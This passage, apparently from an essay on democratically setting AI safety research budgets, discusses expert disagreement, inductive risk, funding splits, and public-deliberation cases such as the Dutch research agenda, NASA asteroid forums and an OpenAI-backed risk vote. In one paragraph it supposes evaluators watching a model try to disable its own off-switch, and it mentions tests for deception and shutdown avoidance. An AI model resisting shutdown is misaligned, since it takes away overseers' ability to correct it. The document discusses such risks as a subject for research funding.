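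Averaging seems closer to what sensible people do. If two doctors disagree about a lump and a third sides with the less worried one, the patient doesn't simply ignore the more worried one. Kitcher allows for this in a footnote, where he says there are several formal ways to treat the problem and asks the arbitrator to judge as reasonable, disinterested people would. But averaging rewards exaggeration, because a group that raised its estimate from 0.20 to 0.60 would pull the average up even if nobody else believed it. Either method therefore depends on the deliberators' ability to tell which experts deserve support.

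### Whether lay people can tell which experts to believe

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that lay people who can't check an expert's reasoning directly can look at indirect evidence, including the expert's credentials, track record and interests, and how many other experts agree. Elizabeth Anderson developed similar tests in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), and argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could apply them to climate change. These tests work much less well for the risk of losing control of AI.

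Credentials can show that someone understands how AI systems work, but they can't settle the size of the risk, because highly qualified people give very different estimates. Hinton's estimate is ten times the median in Grace and colleagues' survey of published researchers. Anderson's test works best in an established science with recognised leaders, such as climate science. When Open Philanthropy was deciding to make AI safety a priority, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. The field has grown greatly since then, but Grace and colleagues still caution that AI researchers may lack skill in forecasting, despite their expertise in AI research. Anderson's test excludes people who know nothing about AI, but it doesn't give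 us a way to choose between groups A and B.

Goldman points out that someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether the predicted eclipse happens. Nobody has a similar track record of predicting lasting losses of control, because none has happened. Shorter-term forecasts are a possible substitute, but in the 2022 tournament the correlation between people's accuracy on the first questions and their views on long-term risks was close to zero.

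The same results count slightly against the superforecasters on the pace of progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Todd (2026) scores forecasts against a later 18-month period in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and finds a similar pattern. Superforecasters underestimated progress, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But someone can be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep control of it, so this test also fails to settle the disagreement, at least until more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

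Looking at experts' interests helps a little more. AI companies' staff gain if the public thinks their products are safe, and perhaps also if it thinks they are extraordinarily powerful. Safety researchers' salaries depend on people believing the risk is serious. The worried participants in the 2023 debate came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from other effective altruists. A commenter on the results argued that superforecasters have less to lose by changing their minds. Hinton, by contrast, resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks. An assembly could reasonably give some witnesses less weight because of their interests, but a person with an interest in a high estimate may still be right. Interests are even harder to judge on anonymous panels, because readers can't match an estimate to an employer.

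The amount of agreement among experts is informative only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own testimony. Experts disagree about the probability of losing control, and the agreement within each camp may not be very independent. In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds.

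Agreement is wider on less specific claims. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers broadly wanted research on reducing AI's risks to have higher priority. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. An assembly can rely on this agreement when deciding whether to fund safety research at all, but not when deciding how much of the funding should go to research on loss of control.

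Goldman also suggests watching experts argue, since a lay person may notice that one never answers the other's objections. This could expose a charlatan, but it probably wouldn't have helped a lay person choose between the two groups in 2023, who understood each other's positions and still disagreed.

### Whether experts can supply facts without values

Another objection, the argument from inductive risk, applies even if the experts agree. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep values out of their findings, because how much evidence is enough depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. For example, people need more evidence that a drug isn't deadly than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Kitcher accepted the premise about evidence in 2011.

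Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. The division of labour gives experts this role, so it depends heavily on whether they can do what Jeffrey described. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has to accept that 5% is the right figure. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that scientists also make such choices earlier, when they classify their data. For example, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the chemical dioxin, counted different numbers of tumours.

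Tests of AI models involve similar choices. Suppose evaluators give a model a chance to disable its own off-switch in each of 100 runs. It clearly tries in 5 runs, and in another 10 it does something odd that could be an attempt or a mistake. The rate is 5% or 15%, depending on whether the evaluators count the odd runs as attempts. Someone who worries more about missing a dangerous model than about raising a false alarm will want to count them.

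Setting thresholds in expert surveys involves the same kind of choice. Saeri and colleagues raised their threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot suggested that some AI risks might already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Calling a risk too unlikely to discuss can also hide a value judgment. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and discuss the risks AI poses today. *Big bang, low bar* argues against this attitude on the grounds that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% risk may be too small to worry about if the harm is a week of bad search results, but not if the harm is extinction.

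The objection shows that facts and values don't separate completely, but the division of labour can still be useful. Evaluators can report 5–15% and explain what the difference depends on. An assembly can also help choose definitions before a survey begins, including what counts as a catastrophe and whether to treat ambiguous results as warnings. Douglas herself accepts that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not that a scientist may believe something because it is convenient. This distinction would allow an evaluator to be cautious about the odd runs, but not to inflate the count to win a grant.

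Many remaining choices won't affect the budget. With the first set of weights, research on loss of control ranks above research on misuse whenever its chance of success is above 0.06. A hidden value judgment that shifts this estimate between 0.10 and 0.15 doesn't change the ranking, but the assembly needs to know about one that shifts it between 0.05 and 0.15, because that crosses the threshold.

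### Ways to divide the money

An assembly that can't tell which experts are right can still choose a budget that does tolerably well whichever group is right. In the example, everyday harms get half the money under both groups' estimates, so only the other half is in dispute. How much that disputed half achieves depends on whether a line of research makes half the progress with half the funding.

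| Use of the disputed half | Value if A is right | Value if B is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All to misuse | 3 | 3 |
| All to loss of control | 1 | 10 |
| A coin toss between them, on average | 2 | 6.5 |
| An equal split, if half the money buys half the progress | 2 | 6.5 |
| An equal split, if half the money buys 70% of the progress | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| An equal split, if half the money is too little to achieve anything | 0 | 0 |

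Splitting the money is very attractive when the first grants in a field do the most good. In the 70% case, splitting gets the assembly over 90% of the best possible result whichever group is right. But some research, such as a trial that has to follow thousands of teenagers to detect any effect, needs a minimum amount of funding. Half-funding two such trials would waste all the money, so it would be better to toss a coin and fully fund one of them.

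A reserved share is a more formal kind of split. The assembly might guarantee 20% of the budget to each of the three lines and allocate the remaining 40% by expected value. This keeps a small field funded while experts argue, so that it still has trained people if later evidence favours it. It also leaves the most important choice with the public. However, weak projects may get money because their share has to go somewhere, and advocates will lobby for a category of their own. A fixed date for reviewing the shares would help with both problems, particularly if new evidence is due, as it is in 2030.

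Funding several views means paying people who disagree about the same risk, instead of spreading money across different risks. Kitcher argues in *Organizing Inquiry* that if everyone in a community followed the same rules and saw the same evidence, they would also hold the same opinions, and that the community might learn more if some of its members disagreed. The family that split up to look for its dog is a good analogy for research on loss of control, where one team could try to train models that don't resist correction while another assumes that this will fail and works on monitoring. The analogy fits less well when people choose between loss of control and misuse, because they no longer share a goal.

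Some of the money could also go to research that would reduce the disagreement. In the 2023 debate, both the sceptics and the worried group said they would change their estimates depending on whether independent evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Tests for these abilities are useful to an assembly whichever group is right, although the debate's results suggest that they would only slightly narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

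Partial lotteries suit choices among individual projects better than choices among whole fields. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund any that are clearly outstanding, and draw lots among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots when its reviewers can't separate proposals close to the funding line, and the British Academy began to draw lots among sound applications for small grants in 2022. A lottery costs little to run, and applicants can't influence the draw by lobbying. It also gives unfashionable projects a chance that a cautious committee might deny them. But drawing lots discards whatever the experts do know, so it would make no sense for everyday harms in the example, where both groups agree. It also wouldn't work to draw lots each year between whole fields such as loss of control and misuse, since the teams that lost would have to find other jobs, and many wouldn't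 come back.

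## When the public shaped research agendas in other fields

All these ways of dividing the money need weights from the public, so someone has to ask people what they want from research and turn their answers into a budget. Organisations in other fields have tried this, with mixed results.

| Case | Who took part | Their task | Who acted on the answers | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
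| Dutch National Research Agenda, 2015 | Anyone living in the Netherlands, and organisations | Submit questions for scientists | Juries of researchers, then research bodies and employers | About €130 million a year |
| NASA asteroid forums, 2014 | 186 people in two US cities | Choose among ways to find, deflect and visit asteroids | NASA's leadership | NASA chose the mission design they preferred |
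| James Lind Alliance, since 2004 | Patients, carers and clinicians | Submit and rank questions about treatment | Research funders, if they wish | Funders paid for some of the studies |
| Dutch climate dialogues, 2023–2024 | 114 citizens and 41 professionals | Agree on priorities for climate research | Research funders and officials | A lukewarm response |

### Nearly 12,000 questions for Dutch scientists

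In November 2014, the Dutch government asked the Knowledge Coalition, a group of research organisations and employers' federations, to write a national research agenda. It wanted a small number of themes, and told the coalition that the agenda should cover only important topics, but not all of them.

The following April, the coalition invited everyone living in the Netherlands to ask a scientist a question, and a popular television talk show helped to publicise the invitation. According to the Dutch National Research Agenda Steering Committee's *From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*, the coalition received 11,700 questions, 7,080 from individuals and 4,620 from organisations. The organisers had wanted juries of researchers to assess every question, but there were too many, so software first grouped similar ones. Five juries, each covering a broad area such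 as the life sciences, then reorganised the groups into 248 clusters with one main question each. About 900 people discussed the clusters at three conferences, after which the juries merged them into 195. The committee wanted no more than 150, so a writing group, mostly staff from the coalition's member organisations, merged them into 140.

The juries required each main question to be challenging, ground-breaking and possible to study within ten years. The Netherlands also had to have leading research groups that could work on it, or there had to be a convincing case for creating some. This last rule makes sense for a small country, but it favours subjects that already have researchers. Under a similar rule in AI safety, tests for deception would qualify easily, while research on the concentration of power would need someone to make the case for it.

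The government never got its short list of themes. One of the organisers' principles was that nobody who submitted a question should come away disappointed, which is hard to reconcile with setting priorities. The Dutch National Research Agenda Steering Committee admits that the juries grouped as many questions as they could instead of choosing among them. It adds that the organisations involved had little incentive to make choices because there was no prospect of extra money. The coalition instead published 16 "routes" (there are now 25), each a set of related questions on a complex subject such as the circular economy.

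Unlike Kitcher's procedure, the Dutch process listed the questions people wanted researched without weighting them by importance. It also skipped Kitcher's first step, because people submitted their questions before learning what research could do.

### From 140 questions to grants

Funding came later, in 2018, when the education ministry put NWO, the Dutch research council, in charge of carrying out the agenda. The budget is €130 million a year, according to Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public*. Much of this goes to large consortia of universities, companies and civil society organisations. NWO (2025) raised the ceiling for that year's consortium grants from €81 million to €87 million, and the 2026 round has the same amount. The 2026 money is split equally among 12 themes, at €7.25 million each, according to IXA's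 *Interdisciplinary consortia for complex challenges*, a notice for researchers in Amsterdam.

The routes propose the themes and citizens don't choose them, but NWO requires each theme to be based on at least one of the 140 questions. Ministries can also start their own calls under the agenda. For example, the health ministry initiated NWO's *Samen werken aan een inclusieve samenleving* (2025), which offers about €2.9 million for research on disability.

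In the third round of grants, 28 consortia shared €131 million, as Research Professional News reported in *Dutch research council announces winners of National Research Agenda call*. One of the 19 projects in the fourth round uses AI to prevent doctors from overtreating a possible early stage of breast cancer, according to CWI, a Dutch institute for mathematics and computer science. Many members of the public would probably approve of this project, but it is hard to say how much they influenced it, since the same researchers might have won money for it from another programme.

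Citizens supplied many of the questions, and Radboud University, which takes part in several of the consortia, says they are central to creating and renewing the agenda. But before a citizen's question can lead to a grant, it has to pass through software, a jury, a writing group, a route, a theme and a competition among consortia. The equal split among the 12 themes also suggests that nobody has used the public's input to decide which themes matter most.

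### Whether scientists ask better questions

Some researchers thought the public should not have been asked for questions at all. One chapter in a book about the agenda is titled *The Art of Asking Questions, and why Scientists Are Better at it* (2017). According to the chapter, the organisers hoped both to solve problems and to make academic research more legitimate, since research is easier to defend when society has influenced it.

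There is good evidence that the public has shaped research agendas in other fields. In *A National Research Agenda and the Self-understanding of Modern Universities*, however, Claassen and Düwell point out that many of the submitted questions had already been answered or could not be answered. They add that researchers were themselves very active in submitting questions, so the 11,700 questions don't reliably show what the public wanted.

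Claassen and Düwell were even more worried about private interests. They argue that the process stopped being democratic once the questions had been submitted, although the agenda had at first looked like a break with earlier Dutch policy, which let organised industry influence research priorities. Researchers clustered the questions, the Knowledge Coalition decided what happened next, and parliament made no significant contribution. Employers were the only group outside the research world with seats in the coalition, while nature conservation groups, for example, had at most a small advisory role. If companies also helped to pay for the research, they might direct public money as well as their own.

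Their remedy is for academics to steer research, in regular discussion with a much wider range of groups, from Amnesty International to consumer organisations. This would limit industry's power, but researchers would decide how much everyone else's concerns should count.

In *A Plurality of Voices*, Molenaar defends the consultation. Some academics wanted research free of any agenda, and he replies that they already follow the agendas of their supervisors, institutes and disciplines. He also warns that when researchers say they are the best judges of what deserves funding, policymakers notice that this claim serves the researchers' own interests. He was encouraged that many citizens asked about the fundamentals of life and the universe, with no practical use in mind. Their questions are modest evidence against Kitcher's fear that an uninformed public would neglect basic science, though people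 who answer an invitation to question a scientist are probably more curious than average.

Scientists are better at writing research questions, as the critics say, but they are not necessarily better at deciding which problems matter. The Dutch organisers made their task harder by asking citizens for questions. Kitcher's deliberators list outcomes instead, which takes much less expertise. A parent who couldn't design a study of chatbot dependence can still say how much it matters that children don't become dependent.

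### NASA asks the public about asteroids

Of the four cases, NASA's experiment with public deliberation on asteroids is the closest to loss of control of AI, because a large asteroid impact would be a rare catastrophe that few people know how to assess. In 2014, NASA worked with ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and think tanks that runs public forums on technology. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) describes the project from both sides, as Farooque coordinated ECAST and Kessler ran the NASA programme that hired it. ECAST had told NASA that a pilot would cost less than $200,000.

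The forums took place in November 2014, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. ECAST chose participants to resemble the populations of their states, paid them $100 each, and limited the number of space enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that participants received background material in advance and, on the day, sat in groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator, watched short videos, discussed four subjects and voted. NASA experts answered technical questions.

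To detect asteroids, 88% of participants wanted telescopes in space instead of the current system or a larger network on the ground. The groups also discussed how to stop an asteroid in different scenarios. In one, an asteroid that could destroy life on Earth had a 10% chance of hitting it in 20 years. The organisers then changed the odds to 50%, or moved the impact further into the future. Nuclear explosions were the most common choice overall, narrowly ahead of civil defence and hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft. But many people chose them reluctantly, and only when a huge impact was likely. Some rejected them even then, on ethical and political grounds. Support for a "gravity tractor", which slowly pulls an asteroid off course, was highest when the impact was decades away.

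These answers suggest that people without expertise can make sensible use of technical information about a disaster they have never experienced. Participants changed their minds when the odds and timing changed, and their views on the gravity tractor moved in the right direction. They also listed twice as many plausible governance problems as the briefing material did. Tomblin and colleagues caution that 186 people in two places can't represent the American public.

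The third subject was NASA's upcoming choice between putting a whole small asteroid and putting a boulder from a larger one into orbit around the moon, where astronauts would study it. Participants preferred the boulder by 76% to 24%, mainly because they thought it would teach NASA more about defending the planet. Support for the boulder was 91% in Boston but 62% in Phoenix, which is a good reason not to rely on a single forum to measure the strength of the public's preference.

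### What NASA did with the answer

NASA later chose Option B. The forums may have influenced the decision, but probably not much. Kessler's team understood that the results were not among the formal criteria, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defence officer, said that NASA had been struggling to choose and that public support was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". But Johnson also considered Option B the logical choice and had expected the public to pick it. So the case doesn't show what NASA would have done if the public had disagreed with its experts.

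The organisers also left out the most important question, whether the mission was worth doing at all, which divided scientists. When ECAST drafted some broad questions about the asteroid programme, NASA managers thought them provocative, and the press was reporting criticism of the mission. The organisers decided to ask how NASA should capture an asteroid, not why. An AI company or foundation that commissioned a forum might be tempted to do the same, by asking which tests for deception people prefer without asking whether research on deception deserves the money.

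The asteroid programme ended in 2017, and NASA has not repeated the experiment. Other federal agencies have supported larger forums but have not used them to make decisions about their programmes. Farooque and Kessler attribute NASA's brief success to a budget, support from senior leaders, and an insider who was willing to take the risk. Two scholars who responded to them in *Boundary-Pushing Citizen Engagement* (Issues in Science and Technology) agree that outsiders need partners within the agency, because a forum organised entirely from outside may have no audience there.

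### How informed the participants had to be

One of NASA's collaborators on the project later connected it to Kitcher. *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment* (Durán and Pirtle, 2020) uses his idea of well-ordered science to work out how much participants in such forums need to know. Durán and Pirtle argue that organisers should explain how a question came to seem important, and that participants are ready when they feel able to decide, without having to pass a test of technical knowledge.

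Durán and Pirtle tried out this standard on recordings of the fourth session, about whether NASA should send people to orbit Mars, to land there briefly or to settle. They list 45 debates among the participants, and classify 15 as about values, 18 as about facts and 12 as about both. Only four ended in a decision. In one debate about funding, a participant guessed that NASA was too ashamed of the cost to reveal it. Durán and Pirtle concede that the briefing material explained little about why people had wanted to explore Mars, so the forum fell short of their own standard.

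Their first requirement is good and would be easy to apply to AI. A briefing on loss of control could explain why researchers started to worry about it and what the sceptics replied. The second requirement is too weak for a technically obscure risk, because feeling informed is a poor guide, as the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed. Somebody with a one-sided briefing may feel ready to decide.

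### Patients rank the questions themselves

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, gives the people affected much more control. It brings together patients, carers and clinicians to set research priorities for one condition at a time. They first collect questions about treatment through a survey. Staff then check which questions existing research has already answered, a second survey produces a shortlist, and participants at a workshop agree on a top ten. Drug companies and researchers who don't treat patients have no vote.

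This procedure avoids two weaknesses of the Dutch agenda. It removes already answered questions before the ranking, and the same kinds of people who asked the questions also rank them by importance.

These partnerships' priorities differed markedly from the treatments researchers were studying. *Patients', Clinicians' and the Research Communities' Priorities for Treatment Research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the priorities of 14 partnerships with registered clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments the partnerships wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

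Companies have an obvious reason to test products they can sell, and regulators require trials before they approve a drug, so the 86% is no surprise. The 37% is more troubling because charities and public bodies have no drug to sell. It still doesn't prove they were wrong, since patients might underestimate what a new drug could do for them, and a count of trials doesn't show how much money went to each kind of treatment.

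The rankings' effect on later funding is less clear. Britain's public funder of health research supports the alliance and has paid for studies on some of its priorities, but funders don't have to follow a top ten. Even when a listed question gets a grant, the funder might have chosen it anyway. A better test would compare funding for questions that narrowly made a top ten with funding for those that narrowly missed it.

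Researchers could make a similar comparison in AI safety. They could ask teachers, parents, therapists and heavy chatbot users to rank research questions about dependence, then compare the ranking with the grants that foundations, governments and companies have made.

### Dutch citizens discuss climate research

In *Democratising science?*, Van der Stoep, Harambam and Willems (2025) describe how they tried to involve citizens in climate research, although few people have direct experience of it. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they held two-day dialogues in four regions of the Netherlands, followed by a national meeting. Citizens first chose the themes that mattered most to them, starting from their own lives. Climate researchers and policymakers joined the small groups on the second day, as participants rather than lecturers. This was meant to stop the experts from dominating before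 the citizens knew what they wanted.

The organisers had hoped to choose participants by lot. They had no access to public records, so they approached people in the street and offered €50 for each event. Too few signed up for a draw, so the organisers turned to posters, local groups and social media and admitted everyone who registered. The 114 citizens were still quite varied in age, gender and education, but some had effectively selected themselves.

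The citizens who took part agreed on priorities under six themes, but the people responsible for the research agenda, who had hoped for new research questions, did little with them. They thought past and current research broadly covered the citizens' priorities, and took this as confirmation that they were already doing a good job.

They may have been right that no topic was missing, but a list of priorities can be useful without new topics, because it can show that a funder spends too little on one topic and too much on another. Almost any funder can find a project that matches a broad theme, so citizens would be harder to dismiss if they asked for a specific share of the budget, such as a fifth for a topic that now gets a fiftieth. Van der Stoep and colleagues conclude that organisers should get a formal commitment from the decision-makers before the dialogue begins.

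### Whether people want to take part

The recruitment trouble raises the question of whether the public wants this role. In 2015, while the Dutch agenda was under way, the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research organisation, asked people how they wished to be involved in science. Most (58%) felt no need to decide on research topics as long as scientists did their job well. Another 27% thought the public should be involved but didn't want to take part themselves, 13% wanted more of a say, and 2% already had a say.

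When researchers asked 376 Dutch adults a similar question in 2023, 37% felt no need to be involved. About 40% wanted other citizens to be involved, and 21% were interested in taking part themselves. The most common obstacle to engaging with science was that people thought they knew too little about it.

The 58% who would rather leave research to scientists are expressing a democratic preference too, and an assembly shouldn't claim to speak for them just because it resembles them in age and education. But their preference was about science in general and depended on scientists doing their job well. It doesn't show that they would be equally content to let two donors or an AI company choose the topics. An assembly also needs only a hundred or so people, though those who accept an invitation may care more about the subject than those who decline.

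Money is a smaller obstacle. NASA's pilot cost under $200,000, about 0.02% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The OECD reviewed seven attempts to involve citizens in designing research agendas and drew ten lessons for policymakers and funders. The attempts varied considerably in subject, scale and method, but the OECD found consistent messages about why to involve citizens, how to do it effectively, and what resources it takes.

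### Where AI safety resembles these cases

The four cases differ most in how well the participants knew the problem from their own lives. Patients with asthma know which symptoms trouble them most and which treatments are hard to keep up, and many researchers don't. People also know some AI risks from experience. Those who have lost work to AI, or whose children can't put a chatbot down, know things about those harms that a safety researcher may never have considered. The James Lind Alliance's method would suit these risks well.

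Nobody has lived through a lasting loss of control over AI, so the asteroid forums are a better model for that risk. But NASA's participants had an easier task than an AI assembly would have. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and the organisers told participants the probability of an impact. An AI assembly would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold. The forums support asking lay people what to do at given odds, but they don't show that lay people can judge which odds are right.

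An assembly on AI safety would also have to compare different kinds of harm, and the four cases offer little help with this. The alliance's partnerships each deal with one condition, and NASA never asked whether asteroids deserved money more than, say, earthquakes. The Dutch agenda covered every field of science, but its organisers avoided ranking the fields. Deliberative risk ranking does compare unlike hazards, but it doesn't cover what research could do about them.

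Public money also funded the Dutch agenda and NASA's programme, so a minister or an agency head could promise to consider the results. Much of the money for AI safety is private, and an assembly's recommendations would have no force unless the donors agreed in advance to follow them or explain publicly why they didn't.

Finally, an assembly on AI would have to work faster. The Dutch agenda took about three years to get from questions to a funded programme, and its organisers planned a fundamental review after about seven. Claassen and Düwell still worried that it could become outdated. In AI safety that could happen within a year, so an assembly would do better to set weights for broad outcomes, such as preventing dependence on AI or keeping control of it, and let specialists change the projects as the technology changes.

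## What the public has said about AI risks

Since 2023, companies, universities and campaigners have often asked the public about AI, mostly how AI systems should behave or what governments should do, and hardly ever how to divide a research budget. One of the earliest exercises came closest to asking that last question.

### A vote on which risks to measure

The Collective Intelligence Project looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about new technology. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a two-week vote it held with OpenAI in June 2023 to learn which risks of language models Americans wanted measured and reduced. The organisers focused on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, partly because researchers can write a separate test for each concern. This made the results easier to use, but it also meant that participants never had to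 choose between work on one risk and work on another.

The 1,000 participants matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They saw pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They could also add their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. Software ranked the statements by their wins and losses, so a score of 67 roughly means that a statement won two-thirds of its pairings.

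| Place | What people wanted to make sure of (paraphrased) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top five | People fully understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| | AI has controls to check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| | People use AI to help others, not to hurt them | 64 |
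| | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are open about what each part does | 63 |
| Bottom five | People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| | The model just repeats what its user will agree with (probably missing a "not") | 37 |
| | Governments regulate AI like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| | AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
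| | AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five statements, although they had contributed less than a third of the pool. This is a good reason to let people add options, since the organisers' own list seems to have missed what many voters cared about, or worded it badly. Chance may also have helped, because statements added late collect fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely, and the two lowest statements also seem to have been written by participants.

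The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores. Oversight, public understanding and governance took the top three places, and all three concern how society deals with risks. Misuse, in fourth place, was the highest-ranked actual risk. Unreliable or untruthful answers came fifth, and "advanced AI", which included systems taking over, came sixth. Diversity and inclusion came eighth, and social and economic effects, including job loss, came ninth.

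The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. That summarizes the votes fairly but doesn't help much with planning research. A voter who prefers "enough regulation" to protection from scams may expect regulation to prevent scams, among other things.

The finding that overreliance came first is also hard to interpret. It rests on one statement that combined two ideas, and some voters may have chosen it because they wanted people to understand AI. The categories for effects on thinking skills and wellbeing came twelfth and thirteenth of 15, and the statement about attachment to chatbots finished near the bottom. Many people may not see attachment as a danger. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, later reported that nearly one in five people around the world considered a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable.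 Opinion in the United States may also have changed since 2023, as news spread of suicides in which chatbots had played a part.

The scores also don't supply the weights required for Kitcher's wish list, because they measure how many people prefer a statement, not how strongly they prefer it. If nine people slightly prefer A to B, and the tenth would be ruined without B, A still wins nine contests out of ten.

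The participants voted without a briefing or a discussion, so their votes mostly reflect what they already thought. The organisers also removed some statements before the vote. Most were duplicates, nonsense, insults or irrelevant remarks, but some were statements the organisers thought nobody could act on, such as one participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Participants did vote on letting AI run wild, which lost heavily, but they never voted on the opposite view. It might have lost too, since the comparison with nuclear weapons did so badly, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in the question and never got an answer.

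### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a follow-up meeting, consider the results and reply to them. Six participants spoke at the meeting. The organisers had contacted the first few volunteers and checked in short conversations that they were serious, so the six were not representative.

They did make the concern about overreliance much clearer than the votes could. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which has stopped people memorising routes, and feared that AI would weaken independent thought in the same way. Another expected AI to become better than people at every decision, and worried that governments and others would rely on it until people lost control of their lives. A safety researcher might classify the first concern as overreliance and the second as a gradual loss of control.

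The Collective Intelligence Project made six recommendations, most of them about monitoring, openness and public education. The clearest proposal for research was to test for overreliance, for example by comparing how often users believe a false claim when it comes from a model and when it comes from a person. The organization also wanted long-term studies of how language models affect people's skills.

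OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It listed work under way, including grants to ten teams for experiments with public input, and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations. It did not name a new test, budget or date. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, an overview of its early projects, promises that the results will inform model evaluations and release criteria, but gives no example.

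It is therefore hard to credit the vote with any particular piece of research. OpenAI had also discussed overreliance when it released GPT-4, three months before the vote, so a later test for it could easily have had another cause. The company could have made its response easier to judge by publishing its planned tests before the vote and a revised list afterwards.

### What later forums asked

Companies have mainly asked the public how their products should behave. Meta consulted 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how chatbots should interact with humans, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The lab uses deliberative polling, which Kitcher adapted in 2011. In November 2025, it held another forum with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United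 States and India discussed what AI agents should do on a user's behalf.

Other forums dealt with law and public policy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions on jobs, housing and health care. ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues* reports on discussions of AI in public services among 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge in 2024. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, mostly about how they use AI, whether they trust it and how it affects their lives. The same group's *Built on Shared Knowledge* introduces an eighth round, on how to share the wealth that AI creates.

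Few forums addressed anything close to research priorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) brought together people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, and looked for places where British policy and AI research diverge from the public's hopes. This could help a funder notice a neglected subject, but it is not enough to set a budget.

A Swiss citizens' assembly addressed research funding more directly. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking areas. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for the assembly. A weighted draw then selected 40, who met for four days in November 2025. They proposed more research on the technical, social and ethical sides of AI and lasting public funding for AI research and development, but they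 didn't divide the money among risks.

The assembly named EPFL as a possible recipient of this funding. EPFL had organised the event and supplied its main expert speaker. Participants rated the university's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that the speaker didn't lobby them, but they couldn't know what another organiser would have told them. An AI safety laboratory that hosted an assembly on safety research would have the same conflict of interest.

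Forums probably avoid research priorities because companies commission them for advice about products and governments for advice about laws. A forum on research would need a research funder to commission it. Some questions are also unsuitable for an assembly. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies can set norms for safety and responsibility but shouldn't diagnose technical incidents, partly because the necessary details might be dangerous to share. Research on biological weapons raises a similar problem, although people can judge how bad an attack would be without learning how to carry one out.

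### How opinions changed

Opinions changed somewhat in the forums that measured them before and after discussion. In Meta's forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found several large and statistically significant changes. People who had never used chatbots began with different views from those who had, and were much less willing to let a chatbot be offensive. After deliberating, both groups had generally moved towards each other.

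At the 2025 forum on agents, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. The Swiss participants reported a more favourable view of AI after their four days, and the change was statistically significant even though only 39 people answered the final questionnaire.

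As in the risk-ranking experiments, these changes don't show that people judged more accurately afterwards. The Colorado poll at least compared its 254 participants with 340 people in control groups, so researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news.

### Public and expert concern, risk by risk

The Swiss questionnaire is useful for comparison because it asked about several risks one at a time. The closest match for the experts is a question from Saeri and colleagues that let each expert pick three risks out of 24. The order of the risks is more informative than the percentages, which can't be compared directly because the Swiss could worry about every risk while each expert could pick only three. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5% on average.

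| Risk | Swiss respondents very or extremely concerned | Experts who chose it among their top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
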